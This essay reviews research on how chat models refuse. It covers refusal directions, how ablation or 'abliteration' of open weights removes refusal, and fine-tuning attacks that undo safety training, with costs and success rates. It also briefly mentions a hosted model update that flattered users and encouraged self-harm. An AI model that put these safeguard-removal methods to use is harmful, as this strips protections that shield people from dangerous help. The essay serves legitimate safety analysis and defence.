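# Does understanding how language models refuse help attackers more than defenders?

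## How refusal works inside a model, and what open weights allow

Companies that build chat models train them to refuse requests for help with something harmful, typically with an apology. Over the past few years, researchers have found numerical patterns inside these models that accompany refusal, and others that accompany harmful requests. People have since used these findings to remove refusal from models that anyone can download. Researchers have also used them to train refusal that is harder to remove and to build detectors of harmful requests. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends a good deal on how a model learns to refuse and on who can access its internals.

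### How training adds refusal

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which already has most of the finished model's core knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this knowledge is hard to remove. Training text broad enough to make a model useful to a chemistry student will tend to include some information that would also help a poisoner.

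Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. The model learns to refuse similar requests. This training does not delete the chemistry the model learned earlier, so an attacker who manages to switch refusal off gets a model that still has that knowledge.

The change is visible in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers released copies from several points in its training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gave each copy 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused very few. The copy taken after supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model imitates example answers, refused nearly all, and so did the three later copies.

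### Refusal as a direction

When a user types a message, the software around the model wraps it in a chat template: fixed markers that show where the user's turn starts and stops and where the model's turn begins. The model turns each token of this wrapped text into a list of numbers, and its layers then update the list one after another. Each layer reads the list and adds its own output to it. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a plain sum:

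activation after layer *n* = starting list + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers, and each activation contains 2,048 numbers. The markers after the user's message are a natural place to look for refusal, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

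A list of 2,048 numbers is also a vector, a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. Much of the research assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in that space, so that an activation lies further along the direction when the concept is more strongly present. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

The usual way to find a candidate direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

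*r* = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (4, 0), because the averages differ only along the first axis. Dividing *r* by its length, 4, gives the direction alone, *u* = (1, 0).

In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that a vector found in this way controlled refusal in 13 chat models. They tested it with two interventions. Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation *x* lies along *u*:

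*x*′ = *x* − (*u* · *x*) *u*

The dot product *u* · *x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It gives the projection of *x* onto *u*, which is how far *x* extends in that direction. If *u* is (1, 0) and a new activation *x* is (4, 3), the dot product is 1 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (1, 0) from (4, 3) leaves (0, 3), which removes only the part of *x* along *u*. When this subtraction is applied throughout the model, most requests that used to trigger a refusal no longer do. Anyone who has the weights (the parameters set by training) can also make the change permanent by editing them, which is called abliteration.

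Steering adds a vector instead of erasing a component:

*x*′ = *x* + *a v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and the number *a* sets its strength. Adding *r* = (4, 0) to the harmless average (1, 2) gives the harmful average, (5, 2), and a model steered this way starts to refuse harmless questions. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes each activation's component along *r*, which is larger for a harmful request than for a harmless one.

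*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that base models refuse some harmful instructions and that researchers can extract a refusal direction from them. It also reports that post-training changes this direction, so the base model's version only partly carries over to the finished chat model. In OLMo 2 1B, Labunets found that ablation barely affected the base model's few refusals, but had a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning and a larger one in copies from later stages. The copies differ in both training data and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one step. Still, post-training seems to build the mechanism that ablation disrupts, perhaps partly from what the model learned in pretraining.

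A direction that switches refusal off may be only part of how a model refuses. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may represent refusal in several layers and components, and that a successful intervention shows one way to change the behaviour without ruling out others.

Probes only read activations. A probe is a small classifier which takes an activation and returns a verdict on some property, such as whether the request is harmful. The simplest sort computes a weighted sum, *w* · *x* + *b*, and answers yes if the result is above zero. In the two-number example, *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −3 would do: the activation (4, 3) scores 1 and counts as harmful, while the harmless average (1, 2) scores −2. (After ablation the same probe gives −3 for every prompt. It has gone blind, because the edit erased the only thing it was reading.)

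An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches from the original result. Whether the model uses the information matters less for a detector. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for models with a hidden harmful behaviour, using the difference in mean activations between simple yes-and-no exchanges unrelated to that behaviour. The detector scored a randomly chosen case of the behaviour above a randomly chosen normal case over 99% of the time, without explaining how the behaviour worked.

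### Who can reach the internals

All of these operations require access to activations, and some also require access to weights. Who has that access depends on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's parameters. A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Intermediate arrangements exist, but most of what follows concerns these two.

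| | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read activations | Anyone who runs a copy | The operator |
| Who can edit weights | Anyone who has a copy | The operator, and customers to a limited extent if the operator sells fine-tuning |
| Who can switch off separate filters on requests and answers | Anyone who runs a copy | The operator |
| Who can watch for misuse | Nobody centrally | The operator |
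| What the developer can do about a flaw found after release | Publish a new version and hope that people adopt it | Change or withdraw the model for everyone |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because copies people had already downloaded would have kept working. Casper and colleagues note that the model was being downloaded more than three million times a month. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

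This applies to capable models too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests before the release, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in biological threats.

The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This limits attackers less than it seems to, because one group can alter a model and pass it on. Open weights also help defenders. Academics and independent auditors cannot study activations through a service that returns only text, and Arditi and colleagues did all their experiments on open models.

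Findings on open models may also apply to hosted ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that attackers could use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one. It is uncertain how often this works. Arditi and colleagues describe the evidence as unclear even for prompts, and they caution that the single direction may not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

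### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge classifies the attacked model's response as compliant. The judge may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice greatly affects the rate.

The simplest way to judge whether an attack worked is to search the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count a success if there are none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, the highest of the eight attacks, and 62.7% by a trained classifier. It was only 2.7%,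 the lowest of the eight, when a language model applied stricter written criteria. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, which doesn't help the attacker but counts as a success under keyword matching because it contains no apology.

The stricter criteria come from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, which turns a response into a score between 0 and 1:

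score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing* − 2) / 8

The first term is 1 minus 1 for a refusal, so any refusal scores zero. The judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5. A confident answer with no specifics gets (1 + 5 − 2) / 8 = 0.5, and Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successes. This standard is closer to what an attacker wants, but the scoring is still automatic, and they had not checked the accuracy of the particular model they used as judge. The three methods also did not rank consistently from lenient to strict. For an attack that wraps the request in fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the language model found a success rate of 37.3%.

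Comparing judges' ratings with human labels helps researchers choose between judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. A judge called JADES agreed best with the labels, and those from StrongREJECT and another benchmark, HarmBench, also did well. But even a perfect judge cannot make up for badly chosen requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation that reported its highest success rates, over 80%, on political requests. It argues that the prompts in such a test may not be harmful, in which case a model's compliance proves little.

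The number of attempts matters too. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several responses passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success in ninety attempts is about 60%, though the attack has not improved. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, gave no successful response to any of the 50 requests when asked each one once in plain words. When each request was tried 100 times with the same wording, all 50 succeeded at least once by keyword matching, and half did by the stricter judge's standard. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

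Incoherence is a particular worry with attacks that edit the model, since a clumsy edit can damage the model's abilities along with its refusals. A damaged model that complies with every request but gets the chemistry wrong would still score well if attack success were measured by keywords. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored refusal and harmful content separately, and compared each edited model with the original on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Neither check establishes that a harmful answer would work in practice.

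### What counts as a gain

A finding about refusal helps attackers to the extent that it reduces the skill, data and computing they need to get a capable model to comply, compared with the easiest method they already had. The comparison matters because attackers could already remove refusal by fine-tuning on harmful examples before 2024, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. If fine-tuning costs an attacker $200 and a new method costs $20, the finding saves that attacker $180. But if someone has already posted an altered copy of the same model, the next attacker only needs to download it, and a better method saves almost nothing.

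Defenders gain to the extent that a safeguard built on the finding lowers the attack success rate, with the requests, number of attempts and judge held fixed. The safeguard's drawbacks count against this gain, including over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

A defence that stops last year's attack may not stop the next one, because an adaptive attacker knows which defence the developer used and changes the attack to suit. Barez and colleagues suggest testing safeguards against adversaries who have full knowledge of them. This test is severe for open-weight models, because the attacker can work on a private copy for as long as it takes, and the developer can no longer change that copy. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The protection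 a safeguard gives an open-weight model is therefore best measured by how many more examples, hours or dollars an informed attacker needs to get past it.

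## The 2024 discovery of a refusal direction and the attack built on it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues previewed their results in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They released the full paper on 17 June, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published it later that year. They had set out to explain how chat models refuse, and their explanation also gave them a way to stop a model refusing. They tested this method as an attack and compared it with existing attacks.

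### Finding one direction per model

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had used different methods to teach them to refuse. Qwen and Yi learned by imitating example answers, while the training of Gemma and the Llama models also used judgements about which answers people preferred. A pattern that holds across all of them is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

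For each model, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at each of the template markers that follow the user's message, which produced a large set of candidate vectors. They tested every candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the vector whose removal suppressed refusal most, as long as adding it could also cause refusal and removing it hardly changed the model's behaviour on harmless instructions.

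The researchers ran the main tests on new instructions and checked that none overlapped with those used in the search for each direction. They had chosen each direction for its control over refusal, so showing that control on the same prompts would have proved little.

### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues tested removal by applying directional ablation throughout each model and giving it 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and had Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Without ablation, Llama 3 8B used a refusal phrase in 95% of its answers, and the classifier marked 97% as safe. With ablation, those figures fell to 1% and 15%.

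The last two figures can differ because an answer may contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful. When the researchers prompted an edited Llama model for proof that the Earth is flat, the output was an offer to help followed by an explanation of why the Earth is round. An edited Gemma model responded to a request for a bomb tutorial with a mixture of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which resembles a bath bomb more than an explosive.

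The researchers also ran the opposite test, adding the vector to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse requests they normally answer. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous and that it was unable to provide the information. It also refused to list verbs, calling the request illegal and unethical.

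The direction seems to affect whether a model refuses, not just which words it can produce. The researchers asked an edited Llama 3 8B to repeat a sentence the original model uses when it refuses, and it did. If the edit had only blocked the usual phrases, the model should have been unable to repeat the sentence.

### Making the removal permanent

In these tests, extra code repeatedly subtracted the unwanted component as the model ran. An attacker would prefer a model that works without this code, and the structure of the residual stream makes one possible.

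The stream is a running sum, so it can't have a component along the refusal direction if the starting list and the layers' outputs all lack one. The weights determine those outputs, so an attacker can apply the projection to the weights instead of the activations. Each part that writes to the stream then adds what it would have added, minus the component along the refusal direction.

In a two-number example with the refusal direction along the first axis, a layer that would have added (4, 3) now adds (0, 3), and one that would have added (−1, 2) now adds (0, 2). If the starting list is (0, 1), the total is (0, 6), and the first number stays at zero for any prompt.

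Arditi and colleagues prove that editing the weights is equivalent to subtracting the refusal direction while the model runs, so the test results for one method hold for the other. The edited model runs in the same software as the original. Anyone with a copy can use a model that rarely refuses without knowing what a refusal direction is.

### Success rates and the system prompt

To compare the edit with other attacks, the researchers gave edited models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier. The table below shows the attack success rates for the six models compared. The last column gives the rates for GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that gets a model to comply when appended to a request. This version of GCG requires a new search for each request.

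| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |

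On the two Qwen models that allow the comparison, a single edit worked about as well as a separate search for each request. On Llama 2, the result depends heavily on the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation. Llama 2's default system prompt has lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's is one neutral sentence.

The wording of the system prompt explains only part of the difference between Llama 2 and Qwen. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's system prompt to the edited Qwen models, the attack's success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model. They also tested the two edited 7B models with 12 different system prompts. The success rate averaged 76.7% on Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and 30.0% on Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points.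 Llama 2 therefore seems to respond much more strongly to system prompts in general.

An attacker who has the weights also controls the system prompt and can leave it out, so the column without a system prompt is the right measure of the threat. The low figures with a system prompt matter more for the claim that a single direction governs refusal. The edited Llama 2 70B can no longer write to that direction, yet with its default system prompt it complied with only 4.4% of the requests, so some other part of its processing must have kept it from complying. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves several directions.

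### What else the edit changes

The edited models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the scores of 11 of the 13 models changed by less than one percentage point. Llama 3 70B, for example, went from 79.9% to 79.8%. The other two, Yi 34B and Qwen 7B, lost 1.4 and 2.0 points. Qwen 7B also dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on grade-school maths problems, by far the largest loss of any model on that test.

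Scores on TruthfulQA fell for all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people into false answers, many of them about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. Arditi and colleagues suggest that such questions are close to the kind that models refuse. When they asked Llama 3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model disputed the premise, while the edited one said there was no definitive proof but listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. The edit apparently reduces the model's willingness to contradict its user, though the flat-Earth answer shows that much of it remains.

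When the researchers listed some requests and asked the edited Llama 3 8B which it would reject, it picked the same ones as the original model, but its reasons no longer made sense. For example, its stated reason for rejecting a request for petrol bomb instructions was that the question was factual, not creative.

Subtracting the whole vector from every activation suppresses refusal about as well as ablation does, but it does more damage to the model. Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, so the difference is (4, 0). Subtracting this difference moves the harmful average to (1, 2), where harmless activations normally lie, but it also moves the harmless average to (−3, 2), outside the range the model normally produces. Ablation moves both averages to (0, 2), which is close to the original harmless average. Measurements on Llama 3 8B fit this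 explanation. On text written by the original model, the loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction.

### What attackers could already do

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. At each step, the software computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to make the example answers slightly more likely. If the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, the model stops refusing. In October and November 2023, four groups reported that little fine-tuning is needed to do this.

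Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used 100 such pairs and one hour of time on a GPU, the type of chip that runs these models. They trained eight open-weight chat models from five organisations and tested them on 200 questions from three categories of harm absent from the training data. The share of answers that broke the safety rules ranged from 0% to 25.5% across the original models, and from 98% to 99.5% after training. With only 50 pairs, Llama 2 13B still reached 93%, although Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make it safe.

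These were fairly small models, with at most 13 billion parameters. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that a larger model was also vulnerable. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, so they needed only one GPU. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests. The altered version refused 5, and its MMLU score rose from 62% to 63%. The whole project, including generating the training examples, cost less than $200.

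Unlike directional ablation, fine-tuning also gave outsiders a way to attack hosted models, because OpenAI let customers train versions of its models on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, did the same to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, with 340 examples. Its rate of harmful answers on 59 test prompts rose from 6.8% to 94.9%. OpenAI, which had collaborated on the tests, began to filter some harmful inputs, but the training examples still got through when the researchers tried again.

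### How much the new method saved

Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5 of computing. The $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent also paid for data, so the two figures are not directly comparable. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) is a fairer comparison. Two weeks after the refusal-direction paper, Volkov reported removing refusal from Llama 3 70B with standard fine-tuning tools in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50.

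| Source | Model | Example answers needed | Reported cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models, 7B to 13B | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | Training |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Number not given | Under $200 | Data and training |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 10 | Under $0.20 | Training |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 (hosted) | 340 | Under $245 | Data and training |
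| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | About 5,000 to 18,000 | Under $2.50 | Training |
| Arditi and colleagues | A 70B model | None | Under $5 | Finding the direction and editing |

At mid-2024 prices, the refusal direction saved attackers no money on computing, but it did reduce the data they needed. Fine-tuning on harmful examples requires both harmful requests and harmful answers, whereas finding the direction requires only harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues had to build a set of 243 request-and-answer pairs for their own fine-tuning comparison, and they describe this as the laborious part.

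Zhan and colleagues' budget included about $135 for writing harmful requests, an estimated $63 for training GPT-4, and about $45 for generating answers and removing the harmless ones. An attacker who used ablation would still need the requests but not the answers, and so would have saved about $45 on data. Public collections of harmful requests make the requests cheap for everyone.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data contains no openly harmful answers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on ten examples that contained nothing explicitly toxic but trained the models to put obedience first. Both then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusal, but less.

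Ablating the refusal direction did not remove refusal more thoroughly than fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3 8B. After ten minutes of fine-tuning, none of the model's answers contained refusal phrases, and the classifier marked 8% of them as safe. After ablation, 1% contained refusal phrases and the classifier marked 15% as safe. Volkov tested edited weights supplied by Arditi's team and found similar HarmBench results for the two methods on Llama 3 70B. Fine-tuning succeeded on 96% of requests in the category of chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and the edit succeeded on 100%. For illegal activities, fine-tuning succeeded on 97% and the edit on 88%.

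Ablation did preserve ability better than fine-tuning. On a shortened version of the grade-school maths test, the original Llama 3 70B scored 91.6%, Volkov's fine-tuned version 87.0% and the ablated version 92.5%. The shortened test only estimates the full score, but ablation also scored higher than fine-tuning on the smaller Llama 3 model.

It is harder to estimate how much ablation's convenience matters. The method requires no training run, and once the code is written, most of the remaining work is a search for a good direction. The researchers reported that this search took about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters and about an hour for the largest. They published their code, and later tools such as Heretic automated the process further. Volkov mentions that a high-quality altered copy of Llama 3 70B was public 20 days after the model's release. Its maker had labelled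 it as abliterated. Fine-tuning would have done the same job, so at least one person who could have used either method seems to have preferred ablation.

The finding probably saved an attacker starting from scratch tens of dollars and some of the effort of assembling data and running a training job. This is a small gain, because the job was already cheap. Arditi and colleagues likewise judged that their method made it only marginally easier to remove a model's refusals.

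### What defenders learned

The paper's main contribution to defence is an analysis of how one jailbreak works. Arditi and colleagues used GCG to generate 100 adversarial suffixes, which are usually strings of gibberish, and found one that worked on a wide range of requests to Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the study.

They then ran 128 harmful requests through the model in three versions: as written, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They measured how closely the activation at the last token lined up with the refusal direction. The match was strong for the plain requests and for those with a random string. It was much weaker with the working suffix, and the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

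To find out why, the researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. They picked the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Normally these heads draw mainly on the words of the request. When the suffix was added to a harmful request, they drew mainly on the suffix and much less on the request, and their contribution to the refusal direction shrank.

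A defender's detector that monitored only the refusal direction could have classified these requests as harmless. The model's representation of harmfulness might be a better signal, because such suffixes barely changed it in a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues that Arditi and colleagues cite. Arditi and colleagues did not build a detector or any other safeguard, and they analyzed only one suffix on one small model. They had wanted to study more suffixes but struggled to find ones that worked across requests and models.

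Defenders also learned that models from several developers, trained in different ways, shared the same weakness. This gave them a specific weakness to train against, although the paper offered no method for doing so.

### What the direction might represent

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They used rules of thumb to select each direction and think better methods are likely to exist. They used several measures to check that the edited models remained coherent because they consider each one flawed in some way.

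The most basic uncertainty is what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding it, but the researchers say it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal, or have no simple meaning.

One of the paper's experiments makes this a serious possibility. The researchers took the directions from four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, which have had no training in refusal. The base models' activations aligned with the direction much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, as in the chat models. The pattern therefore existed before these models learned to refuse, and post-training seems to have given it a new use. If it originally tracked something like danger, ablation may work by removing information about danger that the rest of the model would use, or by breaking the link between recognising danger and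 refusing. The paper's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

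## How many directions refusal occupies, and whether training can add more

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from a chat model's activations is usually enough to stop it refusing. Later researchers found other directions that also control refusal, and some concluded that the single-direction account is wrong or incomplete. If a model had several separate ways to refuse, an attacker who removed one would still have to remove the others, and developers might be able to add more through training.

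Studies disagree partly because they count different things. Some count directions that correlate with refusal, along which activations differ between refused and answered requests. Others count directions that cause refusal when added to the activations. An attacker mainly needs to know how many directions to remove before the model stops refusing, and that number can be much smaller. Similarly, if any of twenty smoke detectors can set off a building's only alarm bell, and forty warning lights come on when it rings, an intruder can still silence the bell by cutting one wire.

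### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means captures whatever separates two sets of prompts, which may include things unrelated to refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by starting with a random vector and adjusting it step by step. They required that adding more of the vector make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

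Tests of the method covered models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the optimised direction suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and it lowered scores less on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite false answers. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8 before any edit, 63.3 after ablation of the difference in means and 67.9 after ablation of the optimised direction. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. Attackers could use this direction to remove refusal with less damage to the model, though finding it takes more computing than subtracting two averages.

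The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions with the same two properties. They call such a region a concept cone. It contains every vector of the form

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λ_*N* *b*_*N*, with every λ at least 0 and at least one above 0

The basis vectors *b* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and their number *N* is the dimension of the cone. For example, if *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

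The λs can't be negative because adding a negative amount of *b*₂ could push the model away from refusal while *b*₁ pushed it towards refusal. Keeping the basis vectors at right angles stops the search from returning near-duplicate directions. The search also tests directions sampled from inside the cone, because mixtures of good basis vectors may not work.

*The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, the project page for this research, reports that larger Qwen 2.5 models support higher-dimensional cones. In smaller models, the effect on refusal weakens faster as the researchers add dimensions.

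A cone shows that many directions can cause refusal, but an attacker may not have to remove many of them. By definition, ablating any single direction in the cone is supposed to make the model comply, so a larger cone gives an attacker more directions to choose from.

### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

Two directions at right angles may not be separate mechanisms. Removing one from an activation leaves that activation's component along the other unchanged. But the next layer takes the whole activation as input, and its output along one direction may depend on the component along the other.

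Suppose an activation is (4, 3), and the next layer adds the first number to the second whenever the first is positive. The result is (4, 7). If someone ablates the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 3) and the layer adds nothing. The second number ends up as 3 instead of 7, although the edit removed only the first direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if intervening on either one leaves the model's representation of the other unchanged in later layers. They find several such refusal directions and conclude that distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

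Even distinct mechanisms may not back each other up. Suppose a model refuses when two independent components add up to more than 4. Both components are 3 for a harmful request and 1 for a harmless one. Adding 3 to either component of the harmless request brings the total to 5, so either can cause refusal. But removing either component from the harmful request leaves only 3, and the model complies. The components would be redundant only if each exceeded 4 by itself, so that an attacker had to remove both.

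### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as those that are too vague or ask for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as help with crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human, two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

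The researchers compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On Gemma 2 9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for vague or impossible requests.

Steering along these directions had much more uniform effects. The test set contained 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. On Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% for the first group and 93–100% for the second. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly for most categories. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests on Qwen, which left the two rates at 50% and 47%.

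At these strengths, the models refuse almost everything, so some of the similarity is a ceiling effect. At lower strengths, the directions for vague or impossible requests increased refusal more gradually, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The directions differed more in the style of refusal. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the models remind users that they are not people, while the direction for incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion.

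The researchers used sparse autoencoders to explain how different directions could have the same effect. These are separately trained networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. A core set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger set was active in only one or a few. Each refusal direction seems to be a different mixture of shared and specific features.

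A simple example shows how this could produce the similarities the researchers measured. Let the shared core be (1, 0, 0), and let two categories each add a part of their own:

category A: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

category B: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1)

The cosine similarity of A and B is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range on Gemma. Ablating A's direction from an activation that contains only the core, such as (4, 0, 0), gives (2, −2, 0), which leaves half the core. If 11 categories follow this pattern, averaging their directions keeps the core at full strength and shrinks each specific part to one eleventh. Ablating the average then removes 11/12 of the core.

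The ablation results fit this picture fairly well. The researchers computed one direction from prompts in all 11 categories and removed it. Qwen 7B then stopped refusing 87.1% of the requests it had refused before, Gemma 2 9B 81.1%, and Llama 3 8B 69.5%. Removing a direction computed from a single category eliminated fewer refusals on every model, between 0% and 73.5%.

The figures for single categories need caution, however. Removing the main safety direction from Gemma ended only 1.8% of refusals in the combined test, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse. The result for the mixed direction is more useful to an attacker, because it shows that removing one well-chosen direction ends most refusals of all kinds, even though eleven distinct directions correlate with refusal in these models.

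### Whether removing several directions works better

An attacker might still do better by removing more than one direction. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-organising maps, which place a grid of points among the data so that different points settle near different clusters. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gives several directions instead of a single difference in means. Ablating several of these directions suppressed refusal better than ablating one, and better than specialised jailbreak algorithms.

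This is evidence that removing a single difference in means leaves some refusal behind. It doesn't establish that several directions are necessary, because the baseline tested only one particular direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found single directions that do less damage, and Joad and colleagues found that the choice of prompts greatly changes how much refusal a single direction removes. Each further ablation also deletes more of the activation, possibly including information the model needs for other tasks. A stricter test would compare several directions with the best available single direction, with both edits doing equal damage.

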